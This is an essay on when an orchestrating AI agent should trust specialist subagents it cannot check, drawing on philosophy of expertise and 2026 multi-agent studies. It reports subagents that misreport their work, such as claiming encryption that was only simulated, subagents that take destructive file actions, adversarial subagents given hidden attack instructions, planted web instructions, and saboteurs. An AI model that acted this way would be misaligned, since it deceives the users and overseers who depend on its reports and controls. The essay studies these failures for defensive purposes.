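# When a generalist AI agent should defer to a specialist whose claims it cannot verify

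## What does it mean to rely on a specialist whose work you cannot check?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers now often build systems in which several agents share a job. An orchestrator agent splits the task, hands parts of it to other agents and decides what to do with their answers. A specialist is an agent that knows more than the orchestrator about the part it receives. Like a shopkeeper with a tax adviser, the orchestrator has to act on answers that it could not have produced and may be unable to judge. To defer is to adopt an answer because the specialist gave it, without checking the reasons. When it is sensible to defer, and what to ask for first, is partly a new engineering question and partly an old question about laypeople and experts.

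Little information passes between the two agents. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its own arrangement in its developer documentation. The main agent sends an ordinary subagent only a written prompt, with no record of the conversation so far. It does not see what the subagent then reads, tries and abandons. It receives only the subagent's final message, though it can reopen some subagents later to ask a follow-up question.

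*SemaClaw* (2026) presents a framework for personal AI agents that deliberately gives the orchestrator a specialist's result without the reasoning behind it. This keeps the orchestrator's working context from growing as the task gets more complex, but it also leaves out exactly what a sceptical reader would want to see.

The orchestrator has more control over the specialist's inputs. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project to write a body of mathematical physics in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The orchestrator sets each sub-agent's role, instructions, files and grade of model, and can attach notes such as a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. The proof checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof, but most work has no such checker.

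### The contract example

Suppose a business with 400 contracts with customers, suppliers and landlords is getting a new owner. Some of the contracts forbid a transfer without the other side's consent, often in indirect wording. An orchestrator sends all 400 to a legal specialist, which labels each transferable or not transferable.

- If the specialist is honest, it is right 95% of the time. The orchestrator, reading alone, is right 70% of the time.
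- A human lawyer can settle any one contract for $500 and is always correct.
- A wrong label costs $4,000 on 399 of the contracts and $2 million on the remaining one.

The example uses invented figures and assumes an infallible lawyer, though real lawyers disagree about such clauses. These simplifications give the question one correct answer and a price for finding it.

### Why checking can be as hard as doing the work

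The orchestrator can sometimes check a specialist's answers itself. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) collects cases where checking takes far less work than doing, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only a moment to confirm. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking another person's data-processing code takes about as much as writing it. Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence that would take years to test.

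The contract labels are towards the bad end of this range. To check whether the specialist read a contract correctly, the orchestrator would have to read it correctly itself, which it does only 70% of the time. "Not transferable" is the easier label to check, because the specialist can point to the clause that blocks the transfer. "Transferable" means that nothing in the document or the law that governs it blocks the transfer, and no single passage can show that. Similarly, in software security, confirming a reported flaw is usually much easier than confirming that a program has none. Even "not transferable" can be hard to check fully, because a generalist shown the clause may not know whether a court would enforce it.

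In an extreme case from computer science, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. One sensible reply is that a person who commissions a program can reject a baffling one and ask for something plainer. This works when the specialist is making something new and has many acceptable ways to make it. It doesn't help with the contracts, because other people settled their text years ago. The orchestrator can't ask for an easier contract, though it can still ask for a clearer explanation.

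Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key does this for a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests does it for code. A specialist can sometimes help by supplying a certificate, meaning extra material that makes its answer easy to check. Without such preparation or a certificate, the orchestrator must decide whether it may believe an answer it cannot verify.

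### Hardwig's argument for believing experts

Suppose that A has done the inquiry needed to establish a proposition and has good reasons to believe it. B has not done the inquiry, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that B's belief in the proposition is then rational, even if B could never carry out the inquiry, cannot assess A's evidence and perhaps would not understand it.

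Hardwig holds that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. Nobody can collect the evidence for more than a small fraction of what they believe. His main argument is that if believing without that evidence were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture came to know more, which he thinks absurd. Scientists also depend on evidence they have not collected. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require.

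Hardwig grants that a patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist. But the patient then relies on those doctors' reasons for thinking that the cardiologist has good reasons, which only lengthens the chain of dependence. Likewise, an orchestrator that asks a second model whether the first is good at contract law still has to trust the second model's answer, though asking may well be worthwhile.

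Hardwig also claimed that B's reasons are not evidence for the proposition at all. He argued that the case for the proposition is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence than it was before, and that any chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who holds the evidence itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this and holds that a layperson does have evidence in such a case. For the contracts, Almassi seems to be right. An orchestrator that hears "transferable" from a specialist with a 95% record ought to become more confident that the contract is transferable, and a report that justifies more confidence seems to be evidence. Hardwig's weaker point, that B's reasons depend on A's, still holds, and he says it is enough for most of his argument. It implies that if ten orchestrators adopt one specialist's label, their agreement is not further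 evidence that the label is correct.

The argument therefore depends entirely on B's reasons for trusting A. Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, whether or not they turn out to be right, and B needs grounds for thinking that A has done so. An orchestrator can have very little evidence of this. In Anthropic's system, the main agent picks a subagent by matching the task to a description that the subagent's developer wrote, which is closer to a self-description than to an independent credential.

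Hardwig also left a large exception. He thought a layperson could not rationally overrule an acknowledged expert on the substance, but could refuse to defer on the ground that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument and ignore the motive. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker sets a similar condition, holding that deferring to an expert is mandatory "just so long as I have good ground to trust her sincerity". Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what follows when that ground is missing, and notes that lacking a reason to trust someone is not always the same as having a reason to distrust them. An orchestrator will often have no reason to distrust an unfamiliar specialist and little reason to trust it.

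### Competent, faulty and adversarial specialists

A specialist can be incompetent without being dishonest, and vice versa, and the two problems need different remedies. A competent and honest specialist still gets some contracts wrong, but no more often than it indicates. An orchestrator should mostly defer to such a specialist, since overruling it based on the orchestrator's own reading will usually lead to worse results.

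A faulty specialist makes mistakes or overstates its results without intending to mislead. It might skim the annexes, or report having read all 400 contracts when it ran out of room after 350. It differs from a competent specialist only in degree. Its errors occur where the work is hard or where it took a shortcut, regardless of how much harm they do, so the orchestrator can learn a good deal about the rest of its labels by checking a sample.

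An adversarial specialist chooses its answers to bring about an outcome that the orchestrator would reject. It might label 399 contracts correctly and mislabel only the $2 million one. It would then score higher than the honest specialist on a count of correct labels, so a good track record offers little protection. The orchestrator therefore needs checks that the specialist cannot foresee, and limits on how much can depend on a single unchecked answer.

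Can an orchestrator tell from the errors which kind it has? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a partial tool. They put the same question to the same model many times, generally at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can come from bias, a consistent lean towards one wrong answer, or from variance, which is scatter between attempts. The share due to variance runs from 0, when the model always errs in the same way, to 1, when its errors have no pattern. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. Combining several attempts reduced the variance.

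For long legal work, this suggests the simple precaution of asking more than once and looking for disagreement. An orchestrator can measure scatter this way without knowing the right answer, but it cannot measure bias, which is where an adversary's errors would most likely show up. The models in the study date from 2025 and were tested mostly on ordinary benchmarks, where a model has no outcome to steer towards. An honest misreading of the law also produces consistent errors, and it is harder to tell from malice when the orchestrator sees only final messages. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that opacity "obscures the distinction between incompetence and malice".

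### Believing an answer and giving its author power

Whether the orchestrator should believe a specialist is a separate question from what the specialist should be allowed to do. A developer can decide the second without knowing which kind of specialist is at work. The legal specialist needs to read 400 contracts, but it has no need to email the landlords or sign anything. Anthropic's software lets a developer list the tools each subagent gets, so that a code reviewer, for instance, can read and search files but not change them. Tools left off the list are absent from the subagent's session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The first principle in its companion volume on agents is "least privilege", the rule that an agent should hold only the permissions its task requires.

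Limiting a specialist's permissions does not remove all its power, because its answers can also affect what the orchestrator does. A specialist's message can contain text that looks like an instruction to the orchestrator. Anthropic's software scans for some such patterns, such as imitations of the system's own control tags, and disarms or flags them. It never removes or rewords what the specialist wrote, so a false statement about a lease reaches the orchestrator unchanged. If the orchestrator makes every transfer the specialist approves, the specialist in effect decides which contracts move, whatever tools it has. Keeping that power from the specialist requires another step between its label and the transfer, at least where a mistake would be expensive.

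### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers study a closely related problem called scalable oversight, which is how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term from Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 wanted to make good use of limited human oversight in training, to Bowman and colleagues, who in 2022 applied it to systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Much of the work still aims to produce training signals. Once a system is in use, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Researchers call the set-up consultancy when a single stronger model argues for an answer to a weaker judge, and debate when two stronger models argue against each other. An orchestrator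 reading a specialist's report is such a judge, though it may be weaker only on the specialist's subject. Because the orchestrator is also a model, someone has to verify its oversight too, which the Singapore report lists among its research priorities. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reported no known documented case of a leading AI laboratory using these protocols in production.

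## Do today's orchestrating models trust the right specialist?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that today's orchestrating models often don't trust the right specialist. They frequently keep acting on one subagent's answer after another subagent has contradicted it. In other set-ups, models that know which of them is the expert still bargain with it over the answer. These faults may have a common cause, even though they look like opposites.

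### One risky subagent among four

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four subagents and a job that involves changing files. The orchestrator cannot change the files itself, so it must authorise a subagent to make each change. Three subagents serve the user. The fourth has an instruction that the orchestrator never sees, which is to ignore risks, to carry out an attack hidden in the task's materials, or to win more responsibility for itself by sounding confident.

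The 1,890 tasks come from 30 scenarios, such as a web page with planted instructions or a downloaded add-on that steals data. Each scenario has 63 versions, which differ in what the orchestrator sees and how many subagents it must consult. The roster may show a subagent's model name, its tier (frontier or efficient), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. These details may also be false or hidden. Mao and colleagues ran eight orchestrators, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, in up to three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents), for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

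In one run, a user wanted to free disk space with an installed cache cleaner, whose script deleted every cache directory. The roster falsely listed an outside model as part of the orchestrator's model family. The orchestrator let the outside model run the cleaner, while the real family member only read the script. Another subagent checked the result after the deletion, and the run ended as a success.

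The main measure is how often the orchestrator still adopted the risky answer or acted on it in runs where another subagent contradicted that answer. The rate averaged 72.0% across the 16 systems and exceeded 50% for 14 of them. GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest rate in the OpenCode harness, at 48.6%, and Kimi-K2.6 the highest, at 100%.

Some of these percentages may rest on few runs, since the benchmark lists only 760 in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. The scores also came from a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. To check its scoring, two experts rescored 96 runs, and a third settled their disagreements. The model matched the experts 92.7% of the time on whether the risky subagent had kept control. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. That is good enough to support the broad finding, but small differences between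 systems are less reliable.

A system can also do badly on this measure and leave little damage. Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest final-harm scores in OpenCode, yet they followed the contradicted answer in 92% and 100% of the relevant runs. A developer who looked only at how the runs ended would think the Kimi models delegated well. This pattern is not general, since Minimax-M2.5 in the OpenClaw harness followed the contradicted answer in 90.9% of the relevant runs and left the most harm of any system.

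TrustFork's subagents are general models with different instructions, not specialists with superior knowledge, so the benchmark tests how an orchestrator handles conflicting reports more than how it handles expertise. It does allow a rough comparison of faulty and adversarial behaviour. In OpenCode, when at least one subagent gave an unsafe answer, the danger reached the final state nearly as often if the risky subagent was ignoring risk (26.2% of tasks) as if it was pursuing the attack (29.2%). The figure was 23.9% if it was seeking authority.

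TrustFork cannot show whether an orchestrator would discount a subagent that it knew had a motive to mislead, because it hides the motive from the orchestrator. This matters because an orchestrator can apply Hardwig's exception for experts with a stake in the outcome only if it knows about the stake.

### Why a safer answer rarely decided the outcome

When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was present in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

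Much of the explanation seems to be which subagents got which jobs. Subagents with safer answers took part in checking in 36.3% of tasks, compared with 23.9% for those with risky answers. But subagents with risky answers took part in execution in 60.2% of tasks, compared with 29.2% for those with safer answers. In one run, a user wanted automated backups. The first subagent got read-only access and described the settings accurately. The second got permission to write and run files, followed a poisoned add-on, and left behind files for a permanent background program. It admitted that it had only simulated the encryption, but the orchestrator still told the user that encryption was on.

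When the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, it adopted unsafe claims in 33.5% of tasks, down from 63.8% when it could choose how many to consult. However, the danger reached the final state only about five percentage points less often. The extra answers raised the share of tasks with evidence against the risky answer from 16.2% to 35.2%, but they also raised the share with evidence for it from 39.0% to 64.5%.

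Timing mattered even more. The danger got through in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. A checker with read-only access can report that a file is missing but cannot restore it.

Corrections also worked less well when they came from the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator still preferred the risky answer after 24.0% of these corrections, compared with 3.3% of corrections from another family. Much of this difference may be due to a stronger existing preference for the risky answer in the same-family cases. In those cases, the orchestrator had consulted the risky subagent first in 61.2% of tasks, and the risky answer still had support in 47.4%. In the other-family cases, those figures were 23.6% and zero.

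No evidence contradicted any answer in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator chose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it heard from all four. How often the orchestrator could see a safer answer varied widely by harness, from 20.0% of tasks in OpenClaw to 51.3% in Pi and 65.6% in OpenCode. In one OpenClaw run, a subagent hit a usage limit while inspecting an archive, and its findings never arrived. A second subagent installed the archive anyway, and the orchestrator confirmed that the files existed and called the installation a success.

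Ordinary mistakes can be just as hard to notice. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional domains over long sessions. After 20 interactions, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse but severe, and the models gave no sign of them. Stronger models released since the study appeared in April 2026 may do better. Still, an honest specialist tidying up 400 contracts could drop a consent clause, and an orchestrator that read only its final message would not notice.

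### What a name does to a model's choice

In TrustFork, the identities displayed for subagents seemed to affect which ones the orchestrator listened to and which ones it gave work. The orchestrator obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. When two subagents' model names were swapped, the risky subagent received work in 79.1% of tasks, up from 64.2%. Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels, but in the paired examples they describe, the set of models behind the four subagents changed along with the label, so some of the effect may come from the models themselves.

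Search experiments separate the effect of a source's name from that of its content more cleanly. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, places to stay and academic papers. They compared pairs of items from different sites in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only the cases where the model picked exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the median model picked the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

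Better sites might have better listings in ways the requirements don't cover. To rule this out, Song and colleagues swapped the displayed site names without changing the titles or content. In all three domains, every model picked an item more often when it appeared under the favoured name, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

They also showed how training can create such a preference. They rewarded three small models for choosing the better of two products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. In effect, the models had learned the shop's track record and kept using it where it was uninformative.

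Missing information made the habit worse. When a listing left out the price, models sometimes justified choosing the favoured shop by saying it was usually cheap. Adding an identical price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested. An orchestrator that receives the word "transferable" and no reasoning is missing much more information, and could easily rely on the specialist's reputation instead.

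Reputations carry information. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models on near-identical papers labelled with different journals' names. The models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. That looks like a sensible use of a name. It made less sense that some models responded differently to a news outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date.

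Telling an orchestrator to ignore names may do little. When Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favour any news source, the models' existing preferences changed little and sometimes grew stronger. Song and colleagues told shopping models that a product's site had no relation to its price, and their choices barely changed. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap weakened the preference by 7 to 23 percentage points. But this replaces one prejudice with another, and the developer has to know beforehand which option the model prefers.

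### Hiding names, proving names and checking first

Mao and colleagues tested three defences in TrustFork, using only Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The table gives the final-harm score on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove identities | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
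| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding identities by replacing each subagent's name with a neutral letter helped most consistently, improving results in 20 of the 24 combinations of harness and measure. The orchestrator missed fewer risks and revised its decisions more readily when given new evidence. But final harm fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two, so the benefit appeared mainly in how the orchestrator made decisions.

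When there was proof that each subagent really ran the model on its label, harm rose in every harness, though only slightly in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues think the proof made the label more persuasive. This is plausible because TrustFork's risky subagent does run the model on its label but has a bad instruction, which the proof doesn't reveal.

The third defence blocked any change to the files until the subagent had made a fresh, read-only check. It improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and Pi, but only two in OpenClaw, where the orchestrator received few safer answers to use. The defence may also be weak because the rule applied inside the subagent's own session, so the risky subagent could do the required check itself and then carry on. In OpenCode, this defence raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds, while hiding identities raised it to 270.

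Hiding names has helped in discussions between equals too. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied agents that answer a question, read a peer's answer and then revise their own, with no judge. For cases where the two disagree, they compare how often the agent switches to the peer's answer with how often it keeps its own. In their model of belief updating, the difference is:

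switching rate − keeping rate = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)] / total belief

The first difference in the square brackets depends on what the agent already thinks of the two answers. The second depends only on who gave them, so it should vanish if the agent cannot tell which answer is its own. Across five models and four benchmarks, showing identities pushed agents towards the peer in 18 of 20 cases. On medical questions, Qwen-32B switched to the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time when names were shown, compared with 51.2% and 48.8% when they were hidden. Hiding names also made it abandon correct answers for wrong ones 64.3% less often, while useful corrections fell by only 14.9%.

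The agents in these main tests were copies of one model, so the word "peer" carried no information about quality. But if a developer hides which subagent is a real specialist, such as a contract lawyer, the orchestrator loses its best reason for listening to it. It would make more sense to hide the brand and model family but show how well each subagent has done on similar contracts, although these studies used different defences.

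### When models know the expert and still bargain

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite problem, whether a team of models can make use of a member that really does know more. In each team, four models answered alone, talked for four rounds and then voted.

One task came from research on human teams. The models ranked 15 items by their importance for survival after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it NASA's reasoning about each item. They scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position, so lower scores were better.

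The expert alone scored about 15. Teams that did not know who the expert was scored 25.1. Teams that did know scored 25.4, even though their instructions told them to start from the expert's complete ranking and avoid averaging.

This design splits a team's loss into an identification gap, which comes from not knowing who the expert is, and a leveraging gap, which remains once the team knows. Almost all of the loss here was the leveraging gap, and the identification gap was roughly zero. Teams in which all four models had NASA's reasoning scored 16.2, so discussion itself did not cause the loss. These tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old and fairly weak.

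The transcripts suggest that the teams compromised. In one, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that the spacesuits already managed temperature. Another model praised the points on both sides and suggested eighth place. In two of the three psychology tasks, teams that compromised more did worse, and teams that deferred more did better. The third task showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance. The models treated the expert's view as one more opinion to weigh. Under the philosophical position called preemption, the expert's view would have replaced their own. The losses also grew as team size increased from two to four and eight.

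Pappu and colleagues then gave stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The expert was now whichever member did best on the question at hand. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 41.1%, comes from this experiment's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. A team that did not know who the expert was scored 28%. It would have scored 47.5% if it had followed a member with the right answer whenever there was one. The difference of 19.5 percentage points is 41.1% of 47.5.

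According to the abstract, this loss occurred in teams that knew who the expert was. But those teams scored 36%, well above their best single member's 29% and about 24% below perfect selection.

| Benchmark | Expert unknown | Expert known | Best member | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
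| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Teams that knew which member was the expert beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, this knowledge closed more than half the gap to perfect selection. So the claim that models fail mainly at using expertise, not finding it, fits the survival tasks much better than the benchmarks. With only 100 questions per benchmark, differences of a few points could be chance. A real orchestrator also couldn't expect this much help, because the researchers already had the answers when they picked the expert for each question.

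Compromise may make teams harder to sabotage. In a separate test, the researchers gave one team member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result. The teams did almost as well as they did without a saboteur. But each condition had only three runs, and the other members had no reason to think that the saboteur knew more than they did. An adversarial specialist is in a much better position to do damage, because the orchestrator consults it on the assumption that it knows more.

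### Too much trust or too little?

TrustFork found models that trusted a subagent too much, while Pappu and colleagues found models that trusted an expert too little. The results differ partly because the two set-ups reward different behaviour. In TrustFork, the orchestrator cannot do the job itself and hands out work and permissions, often before it has heard from every subagent, so whichever subagent gets the work first has an advantage. In the discussion teams that Pappu and colleagues studied, every model has its own answer before the discussion, none can act on anything, and each has one vote, which favours a compromise between their answers.

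TrustFork records a failure whenever the orchestrator adopts the risky answer after a contradiction, even alongside a safer one. An orchestrator that always compromised between conflicting answers would therefore count as too trusting in this test, but as not trusting enough when an expert disagreed with three amateurs. Both results could occur because the weight a model gives an answer depends too little on the evidence for it. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly, but the work on source names and anonymised discussion also suggests it.

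Suppose the legal specialist labels a lease transferable and a second subagent points to a clause that seems to forbid the transfer. If the specialist already has permission to make transfers, it may transfer the lease before the objection arrives. If both subagents can only advise, the orchestrator may settle on "probably transferable", although the lease either allows the transfer or doesn't. A developer can prevent the first failure by withholding the power to transfer until all the subagents have answered. Preventing the second requires finding out who is right, for example by paying the lawyer $500 to read the lease.

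## How can a non-expert tell which specialist deserves trust?

A generalist that cannot check a specialist's answer may still be able to judge the specialist. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, posed this problem in the form philosophers still use. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other, has no reliable opinion of its own, and must decide which to believe. Goldman thought Hardwig went too far in describing a layperson's trust in experts as blind, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other.

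Suppose that one legal specialist calls a lease transferable and another disagrees. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help the orchestrator choose:

- the arguments that each gives for its own view and against its rival's
- agreement from other apparent experts
- appraisals by other experts, including formal credentials
- signs of an interest or a bias
- each one's past track record

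### Arguments, credentials and interests

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. The novice can still see how each side handles objections. If one side answers every objection and the other answers none, that suggests the first knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies, but only as a weak sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

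Speed and polish are even weaker evidence of expertise in a language model, which can produce a fluent rebuttal in seconds whether or not it is true. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that performance in argument is strong evidence even among people. A quack may do as well as a real expert, and a novice needs expertise to tell which objections are good. An orchestrator can at least check whether a specialist responded to an objection. If one specialist cites a clause against transfer and the other never mentions it, the orchestrator has a reason to ask again.

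Credentials are easy for an orchestrator to read but, as TrustFork showed, also easy to fake. An outside test is better, provided the orchestrator has correctly identified the model. The test should measure both the model's knowledge and how often it guesses when it lacks an answer.

How often a specialist guesses when it doesn't know affects how far its answers can be trusted. Suppose two specialists each know the answer to 60% of questions. One guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, so it answers 84% of all questions, and 71% of its answers are right. The other guesses wrongly on only 5% of the rest, and 97% of its answers are right. A ranking by number of correct answers would rate them equally. Real models also differ in how much they know, and a test of factual recall may not predict how well a model interprets a lease.

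Evidence that a specialist has a stake in the answer is often the easiest kind for a novice to get. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The company that sells an AI specialist may also profit from one kind of answer, for instance if it charges for each contract the specialist flags for further review. Goldman worried more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because everyone the novice might consult would share it. AI specialists trained on much the same data could share a bias in this way, and consulting more of them would not reveal it.

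### When agreement adds nothing

It is natural to ask a third specialist, then a fourth, and go with the majority. Goldman used a short piece of probability theory to show when this helps. Let H be the claim that the lease is transferable, and let X and Y be two specialists. When X asserts H, the orchestrator should multiply its odds on H by:

P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)

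When Y then agrees, the orchestrator should multiply its odds again by:

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second fraction equal 1, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A specialist that copies X only 40% of the time also adds nothing, as long as it is equally likely to copy a claim whether it is true or false. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector.

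Suppose the orchestrator thinks a lease is equally likely to be transferable or not, and it consults a specialist that is right 95% of the time in either case. The partly dependent specialist in the table agrees with this first specialist 98% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong.

| Second specialist, also saying "transferable" | Extra factor | Odds | Probability |
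|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19 to 1 | 95.0% |
| Blind follower | 1 | 19 to 1 | 95.0% |
| Partly dependent | 1.63 | 31 to 1 | 96.9% |
| Independent, 95% accurate | 19 | 361 to 1 | 99.7% |

A second run of the same model that agrees with the first usually adds more evidence than a blind follower would but less than an independent reader would, because the two runs share the model's systematic errors but make different random ones.

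A few independent specialists can outweigh many copies of a single one. Suppose ten copies of a specialist that is right 95% of the time say a lease is transferable, and three independent specialists that are each right 80% of the time say it is not. The ten copies count as one opinion, which gives odds of 19 to 1 that the lease is transferable. The three independent opinions give odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, that it is not. Together, these odds make it about 77% likely that the lease is not transferable, although the vote was ten to three that it is.

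In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) objects that this treatment of dependent opinions is not true in general and that its formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. A follower's opinion might carry weight if the follower knows more than the orchestrator about the specialists' records. Suppose that half of the legal specialists on a marketplace are right 95% of the time and the other half 60%, and that the orchestrator cannot tell them apart. An answer from one of them is 77.5% likely to be right. A second business, which has seen the specialists' records but reads no contracts, adopts answers from 90% of the good specialists and 20% of the poor ones. If it adopts the answer the orchestrator received, the chance that the answer is right rises to 89%.

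Goldman's formula can accommodate this case, because a follower who chooses sources carefully is more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one. But the case does count against discarding every secondhand opinion. It is more useful to ask how the follower chose the source. If each business adopts a specialist merely because the last one did, economists call the result an information cascade, in which each business's own knowledge never reaches the others.

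### Does it take an expert to read the signs?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that all five signs point towards real experts but denies that novices can read them well enough when they most need to. Climate sceptics, for example, dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how far climate scientists ought to rely on one another. Scientists in every field depend heavily on colleagues' work, but the right amount of dependence differs between fields, so only someone who knows the field can tell when it is excessive.

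Credentials fail in a similar way, since long-running disputes tend to have well-qualified people on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Levy compares the novice with an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement in someone else's field. If a physicist's verdict on epidemiology is suspect, a layperson's verdict on which epidemiologist to believe should be at least as suspect.

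In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes subjects, which he calls cognitive islands, where only people who already have the expertise can recognise it in others. His examples include moral and aesthetic judgement. Outsiders have no obvious test of expertise in these subjects, as they do with a mechanic, whose work succeeds if the car starts. A beginner with poor taste will choose poor teachers, who will make the beginner's taste worse and the next choice of teacher worse still.

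The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more hopeful. According to *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023), she argues that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can reliably judge whom to believe about climate change. They can find out, for instance, that the deniers avoid peer review. She also counts it against experts if they select only favourable evidence or misrepresent their opponents. On this view, the signs are reliable, and the problem is whatever discourages people from using them.

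Grundmann takes a middle position. He thinks agreement among experts is the best general sign of whom to trust, but a layperson must already know who the experts are to count them, so the method is circular. He avoids this problem by relying on selection within science. Scientists are normally selected through training, open competition and critical scrutiny, so a layperson may treat working scientists as minimally expert and follow the majority among them. The layperson should stop if this selection turns out to have broken down, as it did in Soviet biology under Lysenko.

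Levy seems right about lasting public controversies, but these are an unusual sample. He points out that when a sign is easy to read, people have generally already used it to settle the dispute. Most questions an orchestrator asks a specialist are not the subject of a campaign. Levy also grants that people can use the signs to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which is roughly what an orchestrator needs to do. For example, its developer can give it contracts that a trusted lawyer has already reviewed, and it can test each new specialist on them.

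The orchestrator might still not use the results sensibly. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo complain that most writing on this problem assumes a competent and unbiased novice. The orchestrators in TrustFork, and the models that picked worse products from favoured sites, did not fit that assumption.

### Answers that become visible later

Goldman thought that a specialist's track record might be a novice's best evidence. He argued that a novice can use it without already knowing the right answers, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Only an expert can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right town on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a patient who could not have chosen the medicine can tell whether it worked.

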